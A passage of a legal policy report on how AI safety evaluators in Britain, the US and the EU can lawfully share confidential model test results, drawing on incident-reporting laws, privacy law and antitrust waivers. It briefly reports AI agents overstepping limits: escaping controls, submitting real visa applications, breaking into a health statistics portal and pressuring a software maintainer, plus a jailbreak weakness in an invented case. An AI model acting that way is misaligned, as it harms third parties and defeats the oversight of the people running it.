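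The exchange must also respect "international and trade agreements", such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to protect trade secrets. This condition would rarely stop governments from exchanging material that they keep confidential.

The recipients must also be "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, which is a harder condition to meet. The Act does not define the phrase. UK AISI and CAISI do not regulate anyone, and NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, so neither institute qualifies on the phrase's ordinary meaning. The best argument for including them is that they do the same technical work as the Office does under Article 92, and that excluding them would defeat the purpose of cooperation on safety. EU courts do consider a law's purpose, but they also tend to read exceptions narrowly.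 Because this provision is an exception to a duty of secrecy, the narrower reading is more likely to succeed.

The Commission could try to solve this by making an arrangement with a regulator. The US Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, controls exports, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has powers over online services. But an exchange with such a body would have to be necessary for its own work, and the arrangement would have to let the regulator pass the information to the evaluator, whose staff are able to understand it.

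Finally, the EU must have concluded "confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality" with the recipient. The word "arrangements" suggests that a formal treaty is unnecessary, and the EU's law on medical devices uses similar wording. A vague promise of discretion would not be a guarantee, particularly if the recipient's own freedom-of-information law or courts could force disclosure. There appears to be no published arrangement with either Britain or the United States that covers AI Act information. Without an arrangement, neither country can receive information through this gateway, even if its evaluators count as regulatory authorities.

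Article 78(4) preserves the rights that the Commission and national authorities have under other rules to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It does not create a new power to send company secrets abroad. The Office could still tell UK AISI in general terms that a type of safeguard deserves attention, as long as the warning did not reveal a developer's secrets or endanger an investigation.

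UK AISI may be able to send a report to the EU AI Office, where Article 78 will protect it, but the Office can send very little company information back. Article 78 also does not stop the Office from acting on the report. UK AISI's tests could therefore lead to an EU investigation and a fine for the developer, without UK AISI learning anything from the investigation.

### Incident laws in California and New York

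Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

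The definition is narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over the model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

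Developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them with an ordinary request. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to:

- the state legislature
- the governor
- the federal government
- appropriate state agencies

Before sharing a report, California officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of permitted recipients allows a report to reach CAISI but does not mention foreign governments. A state lawyer would have only a weak argument that the list is not exhaustive, because the legislature named the federal government and could easily have added foreign ones. The argument would rest on California's public-records law, under which a record stays exempt when officials give it to another "governmental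 agency" that promises confidentiality. A report that California sends to CAISI also becomes subject to the Trade Secrets Act, so CAISI could not simply forward it to UK AISI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, and the legislature made the changes in 2026.

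The changes also narrowed the duty. The version the legislature first passed covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. An escape like the one at Hugging Face might have met that test. Fischer and Presta write that New York's law and a similar Illinois law, which also takes effect in early 2027, now use essentially California's definition. They add that no escape so far has clearly met it. The New York act does not appear to expressly authorize officials to send reports abroad.

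### The federal demand of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the White House said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up the previous month and named after his administration's term for advanced AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that prompted the statement. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

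The task force called notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", but its full statement, reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Trump called the memorandum "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that ignored the demand could lose government goodwill or contracts, but it is hard to see which law it would have broken.

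Curi and colleagues point out that the statement also leaves penalties unclear. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, though it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which recommends notifying the government of incidents but describes its practices as voluntary. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised agencies in November to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting, advice that fits a voluntary scheme better than a mandatory one.

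The statement sets no secrecy terms either. It demands "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic towards the affected organisations and the public. Any evaluator can read what a company publishes in response. Unpublished details remain subject to the Trade Secrets Act, and the statement does not authorise officials to send them abroad. It is unclear whether CAISI will see every report, since a Pentagon official is designing the system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

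The agencies' guidance defines a "control incident" much more broadly than California does. It covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody is hurt. The weakness in the invented case would still fall outside this definition, because the model produces dangerous instructions only when a person asks for them in a particular way. Stan reports that Michael's system is also meant to cover such "jailbreaks", so the developer may eventually come under pressure to report the weakness to Washington.

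### Australia's bill

Australia has no comparable reporting duty yet. Its proposed AI Standards legislation would require rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of advanced models, but parliament had not passed it by 11 November 2026, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). One incident gave the government reason to want such a law. When an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

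### Personal data in incident logs

Data protection law applies to any personal data in a log, whatever the developer has agreed to. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, according to the text published by the research group ETO. UK AISI must follow the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while the EU AI Office follows a parallel regulation for EU institutions.

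Both regimes restrict transfers of personal data to other countries. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination protects personal data well enough. British law treats EU institutions as adequate, so UK AISI can transfer personal data to the EU AI Office. The EU has made a similar decision for Britain that runs until December 2031. Even with an adequacy decision, the sender must have a lawful reason to share the data and must not send more than the recipient needs.

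No adequacy decision covers transfers of personal data to CAISI. Britain and the EU both accept transfers to American companies that have joined a certification scheme, but government agencies cannot join it. UK AISI and CAISI could instead sign a binding instrument with data protection safeguards, or an administrative arrangement that the British privacy regulator approves. Either would take time to negotiate, so it would suit regular exchanges better than an urgent warning.

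In an emergency, UK AISI could use an exception for transfers of personal data that are "necessary for important reasons of public interest". British law must recognise the interest, so it is not enough that CAISI would find the data useful. Examples in the GDPR's preamble include exchanges between competition authorities and the tracing of contagious diseases. Preventing an attack on hospitals would be a strong case, but comparing test methods would not. The EU's privacy regulators have said authorities should not use the exception for large-scale, systematic transfers. British law also has a national security exemption that can lift the transfer rules, but only if safeguarding national security requires it.

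Redaction is usually better. Data protection law does not cover information that cannot identify anyone, and CAISI rarely needs a bystander's name to understand how a model failed. UK AISI could replace each name with a code and keep the key to itself. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The decision does not bind British courts, but the British regulator's guidance takes a similar approach.

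Removing names may not be enough, however. In UK AISI's own incident of July 2026, an agent put pressure on a real software maintainer. If the maintainer replied on a public website, anyone who received the exact words of the reply could identify the maintainer with a search engine. UK AISI would have to paraphrase such messages or leave them out.

For part (c) of the invented report, UK AISI should therefore send both recipients a redacted log that keeps the requests to the model and the relevant parts of its answers. It should delete the third party's details unless a recipient needs them, for example to warn that person of a danger. The redacted log may still contain company information or help an attacker, so it must also satisfy the rules for parts (b) and (d).

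If CAISI were the sender, the transfer would face fewer privacy rules. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies, but it covers only records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. It often would not cover an ordinary test log.

### One incident, several reports

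After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California did not require a report and the federal demand did not yet exist. A more harmful incident under the laws of 2027 would produce several reports. Suppose that an agent running on a released American model breaks into the computers of an Irish hospital in March 2027, copies patient records and causes a death. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, the reports would be as follows:

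| Recipient | Who reports, and when | Sharing with other governments |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The developer, within five days for the breach and ten for the death | Outside the EU, only regulatory authorities with a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer, within 15 days | The US federal government; no foreign government named |
| New York's new AI office | The developer, within 72 hours | No apparent express power to share abroad |
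| US federal government | The developer, "immediately" | No published terms; the Trade Secrets Act applies |
| Irish privacy regulator | The hospital, normally within 72 hours | Cooperation with other EU privacy authorities |

These reports would contain different information. The EU AI Office would receive the developer's analysis of the cause, while California requires only a short, plain description of the incident. The hospital would tell the privacy regulator which records the agent copied, information the developer might not have.

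California could send the developer's incident report to the federal government, but the EU AI Office could not share the report it received without a confidentiality arrangement. Federal officials would need legal authority to send the developer's secrets to the EU. UK AISI might receive neither report, even if it had tested the same model before release and could recognise the failure. Only the developer would have all the reports, and it could send copies to each evaluator.

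## Company consent: direct disclosure and waivers

A developer can remove most of the legal obstacles to sharing its confidential information by consenting. It can disclose the same material directly to each evaluator, or it can grant a waiver that gives named agencies written permission to exchange the information for a stated purpose.

The choice between direct disclosure and a waiver matters because a company can share only what it has. In the invented case, the developer could send its technical documents, part (b) of the report, to CAISI and the EU AI Office without involving UK AISI. It could not send UK AISI's scores, judgement or logs unless the institute had given it copies and permission to share them. Under a waiver, UK AISI could send the report and answer questions about it.

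### Direct disclosure

Direct disclosure is legally simple. UK AISI sends nothing, so it cannot breach its duty to the developer, and each recipient holds the documents under its own agreement or statute. The developer can also leave out anything a particular recipient does not need.

The drawback of direct disclosure is that the company decides what each evaluator learns and when. A developer could give one government a full account of a weakness and another a vague summary, and neither would notice unless they could compare the two. The developer could reduce this problem by sending every evaluator the same numbered list of documents and letting them compare lists, although permission to compare is itself a small waiver.

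The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait for access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had raised concern. Anthropic released the model to a limited number of approved partners in June 2026, and EU officials negotiated with the company for access. On 10 September, an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was three months after the partner release, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

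ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August, so for much of that time the EU depended on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate. An agency that gets access to a model also still has to find the weaknesses itself, even if another government has already found them.

### What a merger waiver contains

Antitrust authorities reviewing the same merger have used waivers for more than 20 years. The International Competition Network, a worldwide forum of these authorities, published a model form for merging companies, along with a paper on how to use it (ICN 2005). The two American antitrust agencies, the Justice Department (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued a joint model in 2013. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has its own, and typically asks merging companies to sign it when foreign authorities are investigating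 the same deal, according to its *Confidentiality waiver template* (2020).

A waiver is a letter from the company to an authority that holds its files. It lifts only that authority's duty of secrecy, so a company whose merger is under review in Washington and Brussels generally sends a letter to each at the same time. As the DOJ and FTC's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explains, officials then share information mostly by talking, though they sometimes provide documents. The company can also meet with both authorities at once instead of repeating its explanations to each.

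DOJ and FTC's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* (2015) sets out the terms of the American letter, which names the company, the US agency and every foreign authority that may receive information. The letter covers only what the US agency obtained from the company in one named investigation, so officials cannot rely on it when they review the company's next merger.

Within that investigation, the permission covers documents, data, testimony and the company's proposals for solving competition problems. It also covers company information that appears in the agency's own analyses, and ICN's form has a similar provision. AI evaluators could use the same wording. If the developer consents to the exchange of its information and of any analysis that contains it, UK AISI can send a test score without first settling the dispute over who controls it.

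The recipient protects the information under its own law, so a foreign authority does not have to follow American secrecy rules. When a US agency receives information from abroad, it treats the information as if it had requested it directly from the company. This covers use as well as secrecy, so the agency may use the information against the company just as it could use the company's own filing. The model waiver contains no limit on use comparable to a promise that shared material will not lead to a fine.

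If someone requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act, the US agency claims every exemption that applies, and it notifies the company if the requester sues. When the investigation closes, the agency generally destroys the documents or returns them on request. The letter only describes how the agency treats such information. The agency does not sign it, and it is not a contract. The company's protection comes from the antitrust statutes behind the policy.

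Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, needs a separate clause because countries define it differently. American law extends it to in-house lawyers, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that it does not cover them in EU antitrust investigations. EU investigators may therefore hold a memo that is privileged in the United States. Under the model waiver, the US agencies do not ask foreign authorities for such material. If they receive some anyway, they return it, destroy it or set it aside until they have resolved the company's claim.

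A company can waive only its own rights. Merger files also contain information from customers and competitors, who must give their own consent. The FTC's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality by an interested third party* is an older form for giving that consent. An AI developer could not waive the secrecy of a cloud provider's security plans, for example, or of an outside testing firm's methods. It also could not waive the privacy rights of the person named in part (c).

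Companies sometimes agree to a limited waiver instead of a full one. A full merger waiver covers everything the authority obtained from the company in the investigation. A limited waiver might allow officials to discuss only possible remedies, or only a question such as which products compete. ICN advises companies and officials to consider how much the investigation needs. The American agencies prefer their standard text for almost all civil cases, and their managers must review any narrower version.

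### How well waivers have worked

The best evidence on how many authorities use waivers comes from a 2019 survey with 62 respondents. OECD/ICN (2021) reported the share of authorities that had obtained waivers and shared business information with a counterpart:

| Type of case | Share of authorities that answered |
|---|---|
| Mergers | 67% |
| Cartels | 51% |
| Conduct of a single powerful company | 33% |

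Between about 50 and 53 authorities answered for each type of case. The survey also found that 43 authorities could legally use waivers, but only 25 of these said they actively sought them. Of the authorities with experience of waivers, 79 percent reported no difficulty in getting them. The share of respondents with no experience of waivers fell from 47 percent in 2012 to 23 percent in 2019.

Waivers matter because most authorities cannot send confidential information outside their regional networks without one. Only seven respondents said they could. Even some authorities with a statutory right to share said they rarely used it, especially when a waiver was available.

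These figures count authorities rather than cases, so they do not show how often merging companies agree to waivers. An authority that obtained one waiver in several years may count the same as one that obtains them routinely. More than half of the network's members did not respond, and those that cooperate most may have been more willing to take part. In an earlier survey, in 2012, 21 of the 57 respondents rated the network's model merger waiver "highly useful", according to ICN (2018). None of the network's other work on cooperation scored higher, although OECD (2013) concluded from the same survey that authorities could use waivers more widely.

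Cooperation led to matching remedies when United Technologies bought Goodrich, another American aerospace company, in 2012. DOJ and the European Commission both approved the deal that July on condition that United Technologies sell Goodrich businesses that made electrical generators and engine controls for aircraft. Canada's authority decided that these sales would also solve the problem in Canada, so it did not require others. American law bars officials from showing a company's merger filings to foreign authorities without the company's consent, so officials can hardly design such detailed remedies together unless the companies sign waivers.

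US and EU competition authorities cooperated when General Electric tried to buy Honeywell, but they still disagreed. DOJ was ready to allow the merger in May 2001 if the companies sold Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and opened some engine servicing to a new competitor. Two months later the European Commission prohibited the merger. Mario Monti, the EU's competition commissioner, said the two authorities had worked closely together and that he regretted their different conclusions.

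The main disagreement was about economics. The Commission feared that the merged company would sell General Electric's jet engines and Honeywell's aircraft electronics as a package and eventually drive out rivals that made only one of the two. American officials thought cheaper packages would benefit customers. In 2005 an EU court found errors in the Commission's reasoning about packages but upheld its decision to block the merger because the two companies competed directly in some markets.

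A waiver allowing AI evaluators to share results would have the same limit. UK AISI and the EU AI Office could read the same logs and still disagree about whether a weakness was serious enough to delay a release. They would at least know that they disagreed about the risk and that neither had missed a test result.

### Why cartel members refuse or narrow waivers

Merging companies usually want approval quickly, and a waiver can help them get it. Members of a cartel, a group of competitors that secretly fix prices or share out customers, have much less to gain from one. A company that denies taking part has little reason to help another government investigate it. Respondents to the 2019 survey said it was hard to get waivers from companies under investigation for anticompetitive conduct. They also had trouble with companies that wanted narrower waivers and with deadlines that left no time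 to negotiate.

Leniency applicants are in a different position. They have reported the cartel and supplied evidence in return for immunity or a lower fine, so at least one authority already knows what they did. They still worry about where the evidence will go next. ICN's *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation* (2020) describes these dangers for the applicant:

- customers may sue for damages, and may try to obtain the shared documents for that purpose
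- authorities may open investigations in countries where the company has not applied for leniency
- other members of the cartel may retaliate

Many applicants can reduce these risks with a procedural waiver. It lets authorities coordinate practical steps, such as the timing of surprise inspections, and typically covers the applicant's identity and the likely location of the main evidence. A full waiver also lets authorities discuss the evidence itself. ICN's *Leniency waiver templates and explanatory note* (2014) contains templates for both. The DOJ typically accepts only full waivers, because it believes it can coordinate investigative steps without a waiver as long as it does not reveal the applicant's identity or information.

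Authorities seldom send each other documents, even under a full waiver. They usually get the documents from the applicant and use the waiver to discuss them. AI evaluators could combine the two forms of consent in the same way. The developer would send its safeguard documents to each evaluator and grant a waiver that lets the evaluators' specialists discuss the contents.

Some secrecy rules still apply after a company signs a waiver. DOJ investigates cartels using grand juries, which are panels of citizens that hear evidence in secret. It can share that evidence only in very limited circumstances that a federal court has authorised. Separate rules cover leniency material within the EU's network of competition authorities. The American government can also restrict what an AI developer shares abroad.

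An AI developer's incentive to consent to sharing can change during a single test. Before the result is known, the developer has reason to consent, much like a merging company, because it wants to release its product on time and avoid answering the same questions repeatedly. After a bad result, it has more reason to refuse, as a cartel suspect would, especially if one of the proposed recipients can fine it.

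### Is consent under pressure free?

Companies may sign waivers because they are afraid to refuse, and the antitrust record partly supports this concern. ICN describes leniency waivers as voluntary, but adds that many authorities expect applicants to grant a full waiver as part of their duty to cooperate, unless there are compelling reasons not to. Canada's authority has the same expectation, according to OECD's *National and International Provisions for the Exchange of Confidential Information* (2013). An applicant that refuses may worry about losing its immunity.

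The American agencies promise that a refusal will not prejudice the outcome of an investigation, but they warn that it may affect the timing and raise the risk of conflicting decisions. That warning puts pressure on a company with a closing date to meet, though the delay comes from conducting separate reviews and is not a punishment.

Consent can be valid even when a company gives it under some pressure. Companies often agree to terms they dislike because the alternative is worse, and English law rarely releases them for that reason. In *Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel* (2021), the UK Supreme Court upheld a travel agent's agreement to give up claims against an airline, although the agent had signed under the threat of losing its business. The airline had a legal right to end the relationship. A company with lawyers can also negotiate the scope of a waiver, which makes it easier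 to treat its signature as a real choice.

Privacy law is stricter about consent from individuals. Under the GDPR, a person's consent must be "freely given", which, according to its preamble, is unlikely where a public authority has much more power than the person. UK AISI should therefore not rely on a consent form signed by the third party in part (c).

For developers, the objection is strongest when the same government tests a model, buys it and influences whether the company can sell it abroad. UK AISI has less power over a developer, which can stop cooperating. An evaluator could make consent freer by promising in writing that a refusal will not change a test score. It should also honestly explain the practical consequences of refusing, such as the time CAISI would need to repeat a test. Threatening to publish unrelated criticism of the company would be improper pressure.

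### A waiver for the invented case

A waiver between AI evaluators would need more detail than the merger models, which leave much of the protection to antitrust statutes. For the invented case, the clauses could read as follows:

1. The developer allows UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office to exchange the information described below about its unreleased model. This waiver does not allow anyone else to receive it.
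2. The agencies may exchange UK AISI's scores, its judgement of the weakness, redacted test logs and the technical documents in the attached list. They may also exchange any of their own notes that repeat this information.
3. UK AISI may give the attack details only to specialists whom the developer has approved by name, and only through a secure channel.
4. The agencies may use the information only to assess the weakness, check whether a repair works and prevent harm.
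5. The EU AI Office will not use the shared information as evidence for a fine. It keeps its powers to demand documents from the developer and to test the model itself.
6. No agency may pass the information to another agency, contractor or government without the developer's written consent, unless the law requires it.
7. If an agency receives a freedom-of-information request or a court order for the information, it will promptly tell the developer, where the law allows, and claim every exemption that applies.
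8. This waiver does not cover privileged legal advice, personal data or another company's secrets. An agency that receives any by mistake will stop using it and return or delete it.
9. An agency that discovers a leak will tell the developer within 24 hours. When the work ends, each agency will delete the information, apart from records that the law requires it to keep.
10. If the weakness threatens serious and imminent harm, an agency may warn people who can prevent it, but may not reveal the attack details or the developer's documents.
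11. The developer may end this waiver with seven days' notice. These terms continue to protect anything that the agencies have already exchanged.

The developer cannot bind the agencies to these duties by signing, so all three agencies should accept the terms in writing. CAISI would have to check clause 6, because evaluators from other American agencies may take part in its tests. If CAISI needed their help, the developer would have to add those agencies to clause 1.

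Clause 5 would be the hardest to negotiate because the Office has a duty to enforce the AI Act and may doubt that it can promise to ignore evidence. EU antitrust law offers a possible compromise. In the *Spanish Banks* case (1992), the Court of Justice decided that national authorities could not use certain information from the Commission as evidence, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open their own investigation. A similar rule would let the Office respond to UK AISI's warning by gathering its own evidence. The Office could still investigate the developer, but could not use the documents the developer had shared voluntarily as evidence against it.

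The waiver should work in both directions. Consent would release UK AISI from its duty of confidence for the information the waiver covers. CAISI could argue that the Trade Secrets Act does not prevent a disclosure the secret's owner has approved, just as the American model waiver for mergers lifts the company's protection under antitrust and "other applicable laws".

Article 78 lets the EU AI Office send confidential information abroad only to regulatory authorities, and UK AISI is not a regulator. A waiver could help, as the Commission's competition officials already rely on companies' waivers to discuss merger secrets abroad. By analogy, a developer could probably permit the Office to discuss the developer's own secrets with UK AISI. The Office would still have to protect its investigation plans and other companies' information.

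### If the developer refuses after a bad result

If UK AISI asks for the waiver three weeks before the planned release and the developer refuses, UK AISI should first find out which part of the request the developer objects to. The developer may accept CAISI as a recipient but not the EU AI Office, or agree to share the scores but not its safeguard designs. A limited waiver that lets UK AISI give CAISI the scores and a general description of the weakness would be enough for CAISI to plan its own test.

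The developer might instead offer to report the finding to CAISI directly. UK AISI could accept this if the developer also let the two agencies confirm that CAISI had received the full finding. Without that permission, the developer could describe a method that worked in 70 of 100 attempts as an occasional failure, and UK AISI would have no agreed way to correct that description.

If the developer refuses both to disclose the results itself and to grant any waiver, UK AISI can still share agency information. Merger officials do this regularly. ICN's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019) notes that merger agencies can cooperate usefully without waivers. DOJ and FTC staff, for example, may tell a foreign authority whether they have an open investigation and what they think of a merger's effects. UK AISI could give CAISI a similarly general warning if CAISI already knows about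 the model.

The EU AI Office is harder to warn because it may not know that the model exists. The company's announcement of the model removes that obstacle, but people in the EU may already be using the model by then. The company's refusal to consent can therefore delay the warning past the time when it would be most useful.

If the developer refused consent, UK AISI would have a stronger public-interest defence in English law, because it could show that it had asked and that the developer had chosen to keep a known danger secret. The defence would be strongest for a short warning to an agency that could act on it. It would still be weak for part (b), and for part (d) UK AISI would have to show that a general description was not enough.

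### Consent before or after the test

A developer could consent in the original testing agreement, before anybody knows the results, or UK AISI could ask for consent after each test. Outsiders do not know which approach the existing agreements take. Antitrust experience favours early consent. The American agencies advise companies that waivers are most valuable near the start of an investigation, when officials can still develop their analysis together, although later waivers remain useful.

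Asking for consent afterwards gives the developer more control, because it can read the report, choose the recipients and exclude a particularly sensitive document. A developer may also tell UK AISI more if it knows that nothing will be shared without its approval. These are serious advantages for an evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill.

Developers will agree more readily to share good results than bad ones. Suppose UK AISI tests 20 models and finds serious weaknesses in four. The developers allow it to share the reports on 15 of the 16 sound models but on only one of the four weak ones. Only one of the 16 reports CAISI received, or about 6 percent, would describe a serious weakness, compared with 20 percent of the models tested. CAISI would be missing the reports it most needed, and might conclude that new models were safer than they were.

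Advance consent prevents this selection, because the developer commits before it knows which kind of report it will get. It also saves time when a release is only days away. However, a developer may be unwilling to give broad permission when it cannot foresee what a test will reveal or who will run the receiving agency in two years. CAISI renegotiated its first agreements after a change of administration, and the EU AI Office can now impose fines. A developer that had earlier consented to sharing with either body might reasonably want to reconsider.

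The best arrangement would combine the two, with advance consent for a short warning and later consent for the more sensitive material:

| Part of the report | Consent in the testing agreement | Consent after the test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Scores and judgement | For any weakness above an agreed level of seriousness | For other results |
| (b) Technical documents | None | For each document, or the developer sends it directly |
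| (c) Logs | For company information in short, redacted extracts | For longer extracts; personal data needs its own legal basis |
| (d) Attack details | For a general description of the weakness | For the full method, with named recipients |

The testing agreement would have to define a serious weakness by a measure that UK AISI can apply without the developer's approval, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards. It should name CAISI and the EU AI Office as recipients and let the developer reconsider its consent if either body's powers change substantially. UK AISI could give the developer 48 hours' notice before sending a warning so that the developer can correct factual errors, but the developer should not be able to veto the warning.

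The consent should also continue to apply to completed tests if the developer leaves the agreement. Otherwise the developer could use those 48 hours to end the agreement and withdraw its consent before UK AISI had warned anyone.

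## Memoranda of understanding, joint testing and agencies' own information

If a developer withholds consent, an evaluator can still share information that no law or promise protects. Agencies usually organise these exchanges through a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how they intend to cooperate.

### What a memorandum can and cannot do

A memorandum can settle practical matters, such as which officials may contact each other, how to make a request, how the recipient should store the information it receives, and when to destroy it. Staff can also learn from it what the other agency expects, including whether a minister or a contractor may read a draft finding.

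Most memoranda create no legal rights, so an agency cannot sue a partner that ignores one, though it may trust that partner less. Two agencies also cannot use a memorandum to authorise sharing that their legislatures have not allowed. The US Trade Secrets Act applies to a CAISI official with or without a memorandum, and a promise to CAISI does not release UK AISI from its duty of confidence to a developer. A judge may treat a memorandum as evidence that one government supplied a document in confidence, but can still order the other government to produce it.

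A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding, so careful drafters state in the text whether it is. The UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), a memorandum about access to computing power, ends by stating that it is "not of a legally binding nature". Even a binding agreement can leave secrecy laws unchanged.

### The EU-US competition agreement of 1991

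The European Commission and the US government signed a binding agreement on antitrust cooperation in September 1991. It requires each side to notify the other when one of its cases may affect the other's important interests, and to supply relevant information on request. Officials must also meet at least twice a year.

Article VIII, as printed in the European Union's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America…* (1995), limits all of these duties. Neither side has to provide information if its own law prohibits the disclosure or if disclosure would conflict with its important interests. Under Article IX, the agreement does not require any change in existing law.

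EU law protected what companies told the Commission during investigations. In letters exchanged in 1995, the European side explained that the Commission could not pass such information to the American authorities "under any circumstances" unless its source expressly agreed. The same rule covered formal notifications, which still had to contain enough for the other side to judge how the case affected it. Commission officials therefore had to write useful warnings without company secrets, as UK AISI must in the invented case.

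France objected to the agreement for a different reason, arguing that the EU treaties let the Commission negotiate international agreements but reserved the power to conclude them for the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The Commission replied that this was merely an administrative agreement, since a breach would lead only to its termination. It also relied on its power to decide competition cases. In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the European Court of Justice rejected both arguments. The agreement bound the Community under international law, whatever the Commission called it, and the Commission's power to decide competition cases within the Community did not allow it to make treaties about them. The Court annulled the Commission's act of concluding the agreement.

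The EU fixed this in less than a year. The European Commission (1994) proposed that the Council conclude the same agreement, and the Council did so in 1995, correcting little more than the names of the parties. The Commission noted that the Council could use an international agreement to depart from its own regulations, but thought this inappropriate at that stage. The EU therefore left its secrecy rules unchanged, although it could have loosened them by treaty.

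The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, so it cannot bind the EU to an agreement with Britain or the United States on its own. Even a non-binding text can need the Council's approval. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign an addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland, because signing it involved policy choices that were the Council's to make. The AI Act mentions confidentiality arrangements with foreign regulators, which strengthens the Commission's case for signing those itself. A broad memorandum on joint testing might still need the Council's approval.

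### The five-country framework of 2020

In September 2020, antitrust agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published a memorandum with a model agreement attached. The US Department of Justice's *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework for Competition Authorities* divides nonpublic information into two categories:

- **Agency confidential information** is material that an agency normally keeps private although no law prohibits its disclosure.
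- **Investigative information** is nonpublic material about a case that somebody gave to the agency, willingly or under compulsion, and that the agency must protect.

The agencies may exchange their own confidential information under the memorandum itself. The recipient is expected to keep it confidential and return or destroy it on request. The agencies may exchange investigative information only if a law or a waiver permits it.

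AI evaluators should change these definitions before adopting them, because a test score may fit neither. For example, UK AISI found that the new wording worked in 70 of 100 attempts. If the institute owes the developer a duty to keep that figure secret, the figure is not agency confidential information. It is not clearly investigative information either, because the developer did not supply it. An AI memorandum would need a separate category for results that an agency produced through confidential access.

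The memorandum is not legally binding, and a participant can leave at any time, though the others expect 60 days' notice. The attached model agreement is written in binding language for agencies that want to go further. Its terms include these:

- The agency that receives a request tries to give an initial response within 14 days, and may attach conditions to its help.
- It may refuse if the other side cannot give assurances about confidentiality or use.
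- The recipient may use the information only for the investigation and purpose stated in the request, unless the sender agrees to something else.
- Both sides keep even the existence of a request confidential, as far as their laws allow.
- The recipient gives 14 days' notice before a disclosure in court or one that its law requires, or tells the sender as soon as it can if a court order leaves no time.
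- A leak must be reported immediately, and entitles the sender to end the agreement at once.

Even this stronger text applies only as far as each country's law permits. The US Department of Justice expected the later agreements to cover criminal cases and civil cases other than those under the American merger-notification law, which has its own strict secrecy rules. The participants also recorded that all their countries already had some legislation allowing them to share confidential information. UK AISI has no such legislation, so the model agreement would give it good procedures that it could apply to very little company information.

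### The EU-UK competition agreement

Britain and the EU signed a competition agreement on 25 February 2026. The British government laid it before Parliament in April, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 19 October, as recorded in InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026). The agreement enters into force on the first day of the second month after both sides have reported completing their approval procedures. It is unclear whether this had happened by early December.

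The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland…* (2026) allows authorities to share information only where their domestic law permits it, and does not require them to share anything. When authorities are working on related cases, any of them can ask the others to consider seeking the companies' written consent. They do not need that consent if domestic law already permits the exchange.

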